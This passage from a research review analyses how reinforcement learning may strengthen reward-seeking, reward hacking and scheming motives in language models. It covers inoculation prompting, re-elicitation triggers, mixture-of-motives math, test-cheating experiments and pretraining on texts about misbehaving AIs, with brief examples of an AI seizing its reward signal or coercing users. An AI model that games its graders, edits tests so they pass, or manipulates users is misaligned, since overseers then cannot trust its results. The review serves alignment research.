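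Timing may matter for another reason. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to say that cheating was fine, then used the edited episodes for supervised fine-tuning. This did not prevent misalignment, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent. If the episodes still contained the original reasoning, the model was learning from the thoughts of an AI that had cheated without permission. This would resemble the experiment with honest answers, where deleting an instruction left the thoughts it had prompted. But Tan's and Wichers's groups also edited prompts afterward, and their models improved on ordinary tests, so timing can't be the only factor.

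All these results count against the idea that rewarding an action teaches a model the same thing in every context. They are less useful for deciding between Turner's view and Christiano's, because Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model also predicts that inoculation can help.

### When the prompt comes back

The two-weight example also suggests a weakness, since training leaves the model with a strong tendency to cheat whenever the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such hidden tendencies in 2026, in experiments that all used supervised fine-tuning.

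In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching facts about Hitler's life, mixed with ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual formatting as the Hitler examples, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers included that sentence at test time. In some runs, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behavior back, even though it means the opposite. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the behavior back.

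Anthropic's training differs from this in two ways that might make it safer: the model learns from answers it has just written itself, and those answers include its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference with models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when they were given the inoculation prompt again. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had different inoculation prompts, so results should be compared within each model, not between them.

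| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped it from responding to harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a reliable fix. Dubiński and colleagues think the written reasoning helps because it offers an innocent explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning affects what a model learns from an act. But part of the improvement came from answers whose reasoning the researchers had removed, leaving only empty markers,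 and it isn't clear from the experiment why.

These percentages come from small supervised experiments, so they aren't estimates for Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues' main result comes from tests without the training prompt. The two sets of findings are compatible because inoculation can greatly reduce misbehavior in ordinary use while leaving some of it tied to particular prompts. This fits Turner's corrected description of training as tying actions to kinds of situations.

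However, a model may represent two situations as similar when a person would not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, from November 2026, compares the network's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behavior produce activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This could help explain why a sentence that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt sometimes triggers the behavior.

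### Written reasoning and hidden computation

The evidence so far is mostly about reasoning that models write down, while Turner's 2022 argument was about computations inside the network. A reply to Turner, *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, points out that these are separate claims. What a model writes on the way to an answer may affect how it generalizes, but reinforcing those words may not reinforce the computation that produced them. An update makes the words more likely by whatever change to the weights is easiest, and this could strengthen a different computation. The reply still describes the claim about hidden computations as probably true to a large extent, but less certain than the claim about written reasoning.

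Gandhi and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen. Early in training, it wrote out its checks, such as noting that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. Training had kept the useful search but dropped the written commentary. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes written and unwritten reasoning as competing ways to earn the reward. If training favors the unwritten kind, a model could also do the reverse and keep writing an explanation that its answer no longer depends on.

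The experiments confirm a limited version of the claim that reward reinforces computations. The reasoning a model writes, and the prompt it is responding to, can change what it learns from the same act or the same honest result. The reinforcement learning studies support this for problem-solving habits and for permission to cheat. The only experiment that paired suspicious reasoning with honest outcomes used supervised fine-tuning, and its effect required changing the prompt. None of the studies traced a particular circuit through training to see whether reward strengthened it.

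These experiments also don't settle whether the strengthened reasoning will be about reward. In Countdown it was about arithmetic. In the honest-answers experiment it was often about tests, but the researchers didn't measure whether the model wanted to pass them for the sake of reward, and a model can mention a test because it is part of the problem. Training can strengthen whichever reasoning the model uses to solve problems, whether that is asking what its grader will accept or thinking about the problem itself, just as it strengthened Qwen's habit of checking its sums.

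## How much the model's starting tendencies decide

If reward strengthens the reasoning a model already uses, it matters how often the model thinks about its grader before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's 2022 argument relied on such thoughts being absent at the start. Christiano expected the network to eventually follow the better-scoring rule, even if it didn't at first. A small mathematical model supports part of each view.

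### A policy made of fixed motives

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that mixes several fixed policies. For each answer, the model in effect draws one of them at random and uses it throughout. Training changes only how often the model draws each fixed policy, not how that policy behaves. In what follows, each fixed policy stands for a motive, such as doing the task or seeking reward.

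The probability of drawing motive i is its weight, wᵢ. The weights depend on adjustable numbers called logits, written ηᵢ, through the softmax function, which keeps every weight positive and makes them add up to one:

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

If motive i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the whole policy earns

J = Σ wᵢrᵢ = r̄

The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J. A slight increase in ηᵢ raises wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

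dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)rᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼrⱼ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where t is training time and the sum runs over the other motives. The factor in brackets is how much better the motive scores than the policy as a whole, which is what Christiano's argument is about. The factor wᵢ is how often the model already acts on the motive. A motive with almost no weight gets almost no update, however well it would score, and a motive with no weight at all never gets one.

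In the example of the coding agent with faulty tests, a reward-seeker earns 1.0 on average and an agent that only does the task earns 0.9. If the reward-seeker has weight w, the average reward is 0.9 + 0.1w. The reward-seeker's logit rises at the rate 0.1w(1 − w), and the task-doer's falls at the same rate. When the two have equal weight, this rate is 0.025. When the reward-seeker's weight is 0.001, the rate is about 0.0001, or 250 times smaller.

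So a rare reward-seeker could take a very long time to become common. But how long depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the logits. An algorithm called natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how much it changes the logits. A large change to a rare motive's logit barely affects those probabilities, so the algorithm can make it in one step. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the weights then follow the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how successful strategies spread through a population:

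dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Under this equation, the log-odds of two motives (the logarithm of the ratio of their weights) change at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. In the coding example, that rate is 0.1, even when the reward-seeker is very rare.

GRPO falls between the two in this example. If only a few answers in a group pass a faulty test, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives those answers large multipliers. With very large groups, the reward-seeker's logit rises at a rate of 0.1√(w(1 − w)). The table shows how long the reward-seeker takes to reach a weight of one half under each rule.

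| Starting weight | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 27 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 541 | 98 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 5,064 | 316 | 69 |

Each rule has its own step size, so it makes more sense to compare numbers within a column than across a row. Cutting the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the wait 76 times longer under the plain policy gradient, 12 times longer under the idealized GRPO and only about 3 times longer under replicator dynamics. With the plain gradient, nearly nine tenths of the 5,064 units pass before the weight even reaches 0.01. (Real GRPO groups are small. In groups of 16, a motive with a weight of 0.001 would appear in fewer than 2% of groups, so GRPO would behave more like the plain gradient until the motive became more common.)

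The reward-seeker eventually takes over in every column, as Christiano would expect. But someone who thinks training resembles the first column could reasonably expect a rare reward-seeking motive to stay rare for a whole training run, which is close to Turner's original view. Someone who thinks it resembles the last column would expect only a modest delay before the reward-seeker takes over. These two people could agree about the rewards and the starting weights and still reach opposite conclusions about a real training run.

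The mixture model gives each motive its own logit, but in a real network the motives share billions of parameters, and training may change the motives themselves as well as how much weight each one has. The mixture model is therefore a good reason to think starting tendencies matter, but we can't use it to estimate how much they matter in a language model.

### When motives tie

Reward-seekers, schemers and some kludges can all earn the maximum reward, so the gap in rewards doesn't decide between them. Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results that bear on this. They apply to the plain gradient, in continuous time, when the motives don't all earn the same reward:

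- The weight of every motive that scores below the best goes to zero.
- If two motives tie for the best score and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

The proof of the second result replaces each logit with vᵢ = e^(−ηᵢ), which is large for a rare motive and small for a common one. The ratio of two motives' weights is the inverse of the ratio of their v's. When two motives earn the same reward, their v's fall by the same amount. Suppose they start at 2 and 4, so that the first motive has twice the weight of the second. After both fall by 1, they are 1 and 3, and the first has three times the weight. After both fall by another 0.5, they are 0.5 and 2.5, and the first has five times the weight.

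Under replicator dynamics, motives that score equally keep their starting ratio. This matches Mallen and Shlegeris's comparison with Bayesian inference, in which equal scores leave the odds unchanged. So a small initial advantage for one top-scoring motive might grow during training or just persist, depending on the update rule. Even for the plain gradient, Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the smaller of two tied motives disappears or keeps some of the weight.

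### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that behave roughly like such mixtures. They took 375 multiple-choice science questions and put a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each. They wrote example answers from two characters, Alice, who answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob, who does the opposite. Both characters start by giving their names, so the researchers could see which one was answering.

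After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 of these examples, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. The researchers then used GRPO only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Across five random seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions, close to the original Gemma's 0.65, but fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions.

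The science questions under the two labels were identical, so the model can't have forgotten the answers. It had stopped using the character that would give them. Training on B questions made the model answer as Bob and reduced accuracy on A questions to zero. The result also held in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, where accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. Another version replaced the labels with two kinds of questions, science and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension doubled the model's accuracy there and reduced its science accuracy from 36.5% to zero.

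Alice and Bob started with equal weights. A further experiment used three characters with unequal weights. Each character answers questions labeled with years up to its own cutoff and refuses later ones. The fine-tuning examples were 80% from Cutoff-2024, 15% from Cutoff-2025 and 5% from Cutoff-2026. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025, where both Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 could earn the reward. Afterward, the model answered as Cutoff-2025, the more common of the two, 81% of the time. The ratio of Cutoff-2025 to Cutoff-2026 rose from about three to one to more than four to one, which fits the result about ties, though a single comparison is weak evidence for it.

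Next, they trained on questions labeled 2026, which only Cutoff-2026 answers, and its share rose to 96%. This supports Christiano's view, because a character that began with about 5% of the examples became dominant once it scored better than the others. In an experiment with twenty characters, the only one that answered questions under all three labels used in training also rose from a small share to nearly 100%.

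These experiments are artificial. The researchers put the characters into the model themselves, gave each one a name to announce and tied its behavior to an obvious label. They relaxed several of these simplifications one at a time but found it difficult to relax them together. None of the characters was trying to get reward, and none started as rare as one in a thousand. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select one of a model's existing policies without otherwise changing it much, but not that an ordinary language model contains a mixture of motives to select from.

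### Honest work against a hack that always works

Geodesic simulated a harder choice with the same softmax model. The policy can fail a task, solve it honestly or use a hack. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8, while the hack always earns 1.

A policy can learn honest work first even though hacking earns more reward. Suppose failure earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 and hacking earns 1, and the policy fails 90% of the time, works honestly 9% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.082. The logit for honest work rises at a rate of 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082), or about 0.065, while the logit for hacking rises at only about 0.009. Once the policy works honestly almost all the time, its average reward is close to 0.8, so the logit for honest work barely rises. Hacking still earns 0.2 more than the average, so its probability slowly grows. Geodesic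 found that a run can settle into honest work and then turn sharply toward hacking if training continues. When honest work and hacking started out equally likely, the policy learned to hack.

Those runs followed the exact gradient. With small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point varied widely, as they had in Geodesic's simpler simulation. From some starting points, the policy had stayed honest throughout the exact-gradient run but now sometimes learned to hack, because it happened to sample a hack early and training reinforced it.

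Luck can matter a lot in the case of the coding agent. In a batch of 256 answers, about 26 would be to problems with faulty tests. A reward-seeker with a weight of 0.001 would write one of those 26 answers in only about one batch in 40. Until that happens, nothing in training distinguishes the reward-seeker from an agent that does the task.

Real training runs vary in a similar way. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small Qwen models solved programming problems with a loophole in the grading. In one version, a model could write its own test function and have the grader accept it. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. A model that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach this point than one that had hardly hacked. The learning rate and the order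 of the problems also affected the timing, and repeated runs with the same settings differed.

Some of these results fit the mixture model. Hacking took over earlier when the model wrote more answers to each problem, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to turn up and be reinforced. It also tended to take over earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

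The fixed mixture also leaves out how reinforcing a hack on one problem raises the rate of hacking on others, which they found useful to model. Their simulator includes a term for this effect and tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or anything else for each problem separately. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings. Its predictions of the median time were off by 11% on average. A model that never hacks on one kind of problem can therefore start doing so after learning to hack on another. This weakens an argument from rarity, since a computation doesn't have to be sampled in a situation before it can become more likely there. But the simulator tracks hacking, which a model can do without caring about reward.

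Geodesic's last simulation included three motives. One was ineffective and usually failed. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeeded equally often in training, but the misaligned one usually failed at the task elsewhere. Geodesic ran the simulation three times, changing only how much weight the aligned and misaligned motives had at the start. Success rates were identical across the three runs throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive did well outside training.

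This matches what the result about ties predicts and depends on the same softmax assumption. Geodesic says these toy models don't prove that language models will behave this way. It also suggests how a small motive might overtake a larger one. A scheming motive that sometimes defects during training accounts for the model's good behavior slightly less well than a sincere motive does. Reinforcing the good behavior might then strengthen the sincere motive, even if it started with much less weight.

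### Where the starting weights come from

Language models can pick up thoughts about reward in pretraining, as Turner now accepts. Their pretraining text includes research papers about reward hacking and fiction about AIs that deceive people. Researchers have changed this text to test how it affects models.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Each model faced scenarios in which an AI assistant could take an aligned or a misaligned action. The model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly raised it to 51%, while documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9%. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

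Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Even the model trained on extra text about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. So later training doesn't simply preserve the tendencies set by pretraining. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, and it measured misaligned choices in general, not reward-seeking.

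An earlier Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, addressed reward more directly. Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on one of two sets of synthetic documents about Claude. One set described Claude as driven to maximize reward, and the other as never reward hacking. Both sets discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of a model doing it. In the largest model, the first set raised the share of answers with reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 7.3%, and the second raised it to 2.2%. Some documents in the second set explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so even documents that describe a model as never reward hacking can teach it to think about reward.

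Treating these percentages as weights in a mixture gives a sense of scale, though that isn't what they are. In the coding example, raising the reward-seeker's starting weight from 0.005 to 0.073 would cut the time it takes to reach one half from about 1,050 units to 89 under the plain gradient, but only from 53 to 25 under replicator dynamics.

More realistic later training removed most of the effect of the documents. But in a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after supervised fine-tuning and trained them in a simple reinforcement learning environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, but those earlier trained on documents about a reward-maximizing Claude showed substantially more reward-seeking. This is consistent with fine-tuning having made the motive rare without removing it. The result is preliminary, but it is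 the most direct evidence here that training on documents about reward can affect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning can also set the starting weights, including by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) turned the Countdown number game into a coding task where a model can either solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the test passes anyway. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by an OpenAI model, 1.2% of which cheated. The models hardly ever cheated right after fine-tuning, but two of them reached cheating rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, so the effect of the examples depends on the model.

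Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. One small model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, and the share affected only how soon it reached that rate. In another model, the 5% version leveled off at cheating about 19% of the time, while the others reached roughly 45–52%. The first result looks like the mixture model, in which a better-scoring behavior takes over from any starting weight above zero. In the second, the same process may have been unfinished, or something other than reward may have been limiting the cheating.

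Developers would like to use starting weights to make good motives survive reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research has made this its main research goal and says that the field has not yet seriously tested how much a good starting point can help. But *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning may now use at least as much computing power as pretraining, which gives a model's character plenty of opportunity to drift.

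OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers used some of Tice and colleagues' documents to train one version on text about good AIs and another on text about bad AIs, then put both through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning. The version trained on text about good AIs still did better on questions like those in the documents. The two versions showed no consistent difference in realistic chats, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither differed clearly from a model trained without the extra documents.

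In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model had read determined which of two motives it usually acted on when its fine-tuning data fit both. They trained one model on documents about fictional dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions where both motives lead to the same choice. When they later tested decisions where the motives conflict, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

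Then the researchers replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, but the result probably carries over to policy-gradient training. A strong starting tendency can decide which motive a model learns when two fit the training data equally well, but a slightly better fit for the other motive can override it. Real graders that make predictable errors give reward-seeking that kind of advantage over doing the task.

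Replacing the supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a different model that answered without writing out its reasoning, reading about the charter made a 34% difference after supervised fine-tuning but only an 8% difference after reinforcement learning, and all the models ended up choosing profit slightly more often than not. Versions that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. The mixture model doesn't predict this, since two tied motives should keep their starting ratio or move further apart. Perhaps the motives weren't quite tied, because finding the cheapest crew takes less work than checking seven rules.

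## Whether training on many tasks favours reward-seeking

Developers train language models on many kinds of task in the same run, from algebra to fixing software, while most experiments so far have used only one or a few. Several researchers expect this variety to favor reward-seeking. Working out what will be rewarded can help with any task that has a grader, whereas a narrower skill, such as spotting trash, helps only with the tasks that call for it. Højmark and colleagues give this as one reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

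*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this with how language models learn from text. Training on a passage makes the model more likely to repeat that passage, but it also strengthens general patterns that would have helped to predict it. Those patterns apply to many other passages, so they receive more updates overall. Similarly, when a model has no ready-made habit for a task but can tell what would score well, the update strengthens whatever general motive led it to the right action.

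### Ten jobs for the robot

To see the size of this effect, suppose the robot from the three-feature example now has ten jobs, such as picking up trash, wiping tables and watering plants. Each job has one feature that is on only during that job, like "trash ahead" or "spill ahead". The feature "this will be rewarded" is on during all ten. As before, the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1. A batch contains one rewarded attempt at each job, and the algorithm averages the ten updates.

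Rewarding an action that had a probability of 0.50 raises the weight of every active feature by 0.5. The feature "This will be rewarded" gets this increase in all ten attempts, so its average gain is 0.5 per attempt. "Trash ahead" gets it in only one of the ten, so its average gain is 0.05.

The ratio stays at ten to one in later batches. By the time the robot does each job with probability 0.95, the shared weight is about 2.68 and each job's own weight is about 0.27. If the robot then starts an eleventh job, whose own feature still has a weight of zero, it acts with probability 0.94 as long as it predicts a reward.

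Training on many tasks also weakens Turner's argument that a robot already good at its job has little to gain from a new thought about reward. The robot's trash habit doesn't activate when it first meets a spill, so each new job is another chance for training to reinforce the general feature before a habit specific to that job has formed.

### Instructions are general too

A feature called "the instructions ask for this" would also be on in all ten jobs, and its weight would gain exactly as much as the weight on "this will be rewarded". A computation for following instructions would therefore have the same advantage over a trash-finding circuit as one for seeking reward. The example shows that training on many tasks favors general computations over narrow ones, but it gives no reason to expect the general computation to be about reward.

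As in the example of the coding agent, the rewarded action can differ from what the instructions ask for when graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tasks and rewards the opposite of what the instructions ask for. A batch again contains one rewarded attempt at each task. The weight on "this will be rewarded" still gains 0.5, but the weight on "the instructions ask for this" gains only 0.4, because the faulty tasks reduce it.

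The model could also follow instructions and learn exceptions. If all 100 faults are different, each exception is useful on only one task and its weight gains 0.0005. If all 100 are the same fault, such as a test that never checks negative numbers, a single exception covers them and gains 0.05, a hundred times as much. That gain stays at 0.05 if the company adds more tasks with the same proportion of faults. Variety in the graders' mistakes therefore favors reward-seeking over instruction-following with exceptions, and training on many tasks doesn't guarantee that variety.

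Researchers can also set instructions against reward. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the instructions call for one kind of number, but a field in the prompt suggests that another kind earns reward. A late training checkpoint followed this hint more often than an early one did.

### Two kinds of episode

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post by a co-author of an earlier anti-scheming paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, turned the generality argument into a mathematical model. The model divides episodes into two kinds. In a reward-seeking episode, the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other episode, it relies on habits suited to the particular environment (a kind of task and its grader).

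Let p be the chance of a reward-seeking episode. The average reward in those episodes is the reward-seeking skill, x, and the average reward in the others is the local skill, y. Expected reward in one environment is then

p · x + (1 − p) · y

This model resembles the mixture of fixed motives in the previous section, except that both skills can improve to 1, so an AI can in principle get perfect scores without thinking about reward. A better-scoring motive always won eventually in the fixed mixture, but here it can lose permanently because local skill may overtake it while it is still rare.

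The post treats p, x and y as sigmoids of adjustable numbers, their logits. Written out from its description, with policy-gradient updates, the rates of change in a single environment are:

logit of p: αₚ · p(1 − p) · (x − y)

logit of x: αₓ · p · x(1 − x)

logit of y: αᵧ · (1 − p) · y(1 − y)

The difference x − y is the skill gap. When it is positive, training makes reasoning about reward more common. The three α's are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training. The factors p and 1 − p in the last two lines represent how often the AI practices each skill. For example, an AI that reasons about reward in 1% of its episodes practices its local skill in the other 99%.

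With one environment, the post finds that reward-seeking can win from a low starting probability in two ways. It can start with a higher score than local skill, provided local skill doesn't improve too fast, or it can start with the same score and improve so quickly that it soon scores higher.

When an AI trains in several environments, part of each update in one environment carries over to the others, which the post calls transfer. For example, reasoning about the grader while fixing a bug might make the AI more likely to reason about the grader while writing an essay. The habit of reasoning about reward, skill at it and the local skills can each transfer to a different degree. If the environments are all alike, adding more has the same effect as raising the learnabilities in a single environment, and the learnabilities of the quantities that transfer best rise the most.

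### How many environments it takes

The post's main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The post calls the number needed the critical diversity. The relationship is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This holds when reward-seeking starts with a positive skill gap, the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well, and local skills hardly transfer at all.

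A simple case shows where the line comes from. Suppose reward-seeking episodes earn 0.8 at first, other episodes earn 0.5, and every learnability is 1. The habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between N identical environments, so its logit rises N times as fast as it would in one. Neither skill transfers. While p is tiny, the two rates that matter are approximately

logit of p: N · p · (x − y)

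logit of y: y(1 − y)

Reward-seeking has to become common before local skill passes 0.8, because after that the skill gap is negative and training makes reward-seeking rarer. Whether it does so depends on N and p only through their product, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, ten times as many environments make up for it. Solving the equations shows that reward-seeking becomes common in time only if N · p starts above about 1.2. The last column of the table shows what happens when only a tenth of each update to the habit carries over.

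| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Environments needed, full transfer | Environments needed, one-tenth transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | about 1,200 | about 12,000 |
| 0.01% | about 12,000 | about 120,000 |

The outcome changes sharply near the threshold. With 100 environments, reward-seeking that starts at 1% of episodes rises to around 5% and then declines, but with 150 it becomes dominant. A developer who had tested a training method on 100 environments would see little reason to worry about using it on 150.

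The numbers depend heavily on the assumption about local skills. If both skills also transferred fully, all three rates would rise together, and adding identical environments would only produce the same outcome sooner. Ordinary skills clearly transfer to some extent, since learning to debug one program helps with debugging another. Variety favors reward-seeking in this simple case only if the habit of thinking about graders, or the skill at it, transfers better than skill at the tasks themselves, and nobody has shown that for language models.

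*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another. It places each environment at a point in an abstract space, and transfer between environments weakens with distance. Starting tendencies, skills and learnabilities vary at random. Reward-seeking still increases with the number of environments if it helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The boundary again looks roughly straight for several arrangements of the environments. Before comparing them, the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to bring the critical diversity into a convenient range, so the slopes are informative but the number of environments at which the change happens is not.

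Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) describes two related possibilities. In the first, larger models are better at predicting what their graders will reward, so reasoning about how to satisfy a grader earns reward in more environments. Success in one environment makes the model more likely to reason the same way in others, and the habit becomes more common as models grow. In the second, satisfying the grader is harder to learn than doing the task correctly, but once learned, the skill transfers to new environments. With enough environments, even a small initial tendency to satisfy the grader could become dominant.

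Apollo Research calls these toy examples, not predictions about real systems. It does hypothesize that if such a law holds and its mechanism is robust, the details of training would change when the problem appears, but not whether it does. In the simple case above, however, adding environments doesn't make a rare reward-seeking habit win if local skills transfer well enough or if good graders remove the skill gap.

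### Costs and borrowed skill

A commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted its model to include how hard each skill is to learn, which could strengthen the case for or against training favouring reward-seeking. One reward-seeking skill that works everywhere might be much easier to learn than thousands of local skills. Training would then converge on reward-seeking, however rare it was initially. But reward-seeking might depend on local skill in every environment. Knowing how a test will check a sorting function doesn't help a network that can't write one. If reward-seeking does depend on local skill, the network would have to learn both, and could do better by improving only the local skill.

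The author had considered this kind of dependence and drawn the opposite conclusion. The model assumes that when an AI gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it doesn't improve in episodes where it does think about reward. The author calls this assumption probably unrealistic and, in a footnote, suggests a variant in which skill gained without thinking about reward (local skill) also raises reward-seeking skill, but not the other way around. Reward-seeking wins more easily in this variant because practice at the task no longer closes the gap between the two skills. The author left the variant out to study the harder case for reward-seeking.

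Each argument could be right about a different kind of grader. If a model already knows how to do a task, reasoning about an accurate grader takes time and doesn't improve its score. If the grader makes predictable mistakes, reasoning about them earns points that the model couldn't get by doing the task well. Training pressure against unnecessary reasoning would therefore remove reward-seeking from environments with accurate graders but might leave it in environments where graders make predictable mistakes. *Physics of RL* assumes that developers don't penalize long reasoning, which removes one source of that pressure.

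Another commenter welcomed the distinction between a motive and how quickly an AI with that motive can improve, which the behavioral selection model had not made. An AI that explicitly thinks about reward might try more strategies and apply what it learns elsewhere. But the commenter thought it quite plausible that narrower motives would make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. An AI that cares about fast code may discover a clever algorithm sooner than one that keeps thinking about how it will be graded. The learnability gap could therefore favor narrower motives, and the behavioral selection model provides no way to tell which outcome is more likely.

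### Other things that generalize

Arithmetic also generalizes well across environments, as one commenter pointed out, and it isn't reward-seeking. The equations contain nothing specific to reward, and would give the same results if x stood for the score in episodes where the AI does careful sums, checks its work or follows instructions. The author says that much of the discussion would apply equally to power-seeking, or to any pattern of reasoning that helps in enough of training. This makes the model more widely useful, but the case for reward in particular then depends on what one assumes about the skill gap and transfer.

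A further objection is that the model combines two distinctions: whether an AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something in the world that it can influence. The commenter who raised this imagined an AI meant to improve someone's health, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Treats the grader as part of the world | Treats the grader as fixed |
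|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plans to seize control of its reward signal | Plans to force the user into endless exercise |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Stumbles on a way to tamper with its reward, and training reinforces it | Stumbles on threats that make the user exercise, and training reinforces them |

*Physics of RL* compares thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it with simply taking actions that lead to high reward. These correspond roughly to the top left and bottom right of the table. In the same discussion, the author said the aim was not to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and that an AI that gives helpful exercise advice could also be a reward-seeker. The author also left open whether the AI thinks reward is the grader's opinion, a change to its weights or a number in memory.

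The objection matters for any experiment based on the model. Planning ahead is useful in many environments, whether or not the AI thinks about its grader. If training on more tasks made an AI plan more, and its plans sometimes mentioned the grader, researchers could mistake an increase in planning for an increase in reward-seeking. To tell the two apart, they would need to count episodes in which the AI plans but takes the grader as fixed.

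### Testing the prediction

The author of *Physics of RL* thinks it would be hopelessly difficult to check the model's assumptions in existing large training runs, and proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity:

1. Choose environments where reasoning about reward gives the model a higher score, or fine-tune the model until it does.
2. Fine-tune the model to reason about reward often enough that a small training run will reinforce it.
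3. Run reinforcement learning on each environment separately. Check whether reward-seeking grows along an S-shaped curve, whether larger skill gaps make it grow faster, and how much the habit and each skill transfer to environments left out of training.
4. Train on groups of environments, and check whether reward-seeking can win from a lower starting probability when the group is larger.

The third step would measure whether skill at reasoning about reward really transfers better than local skill. The fourth tests the scaling law.

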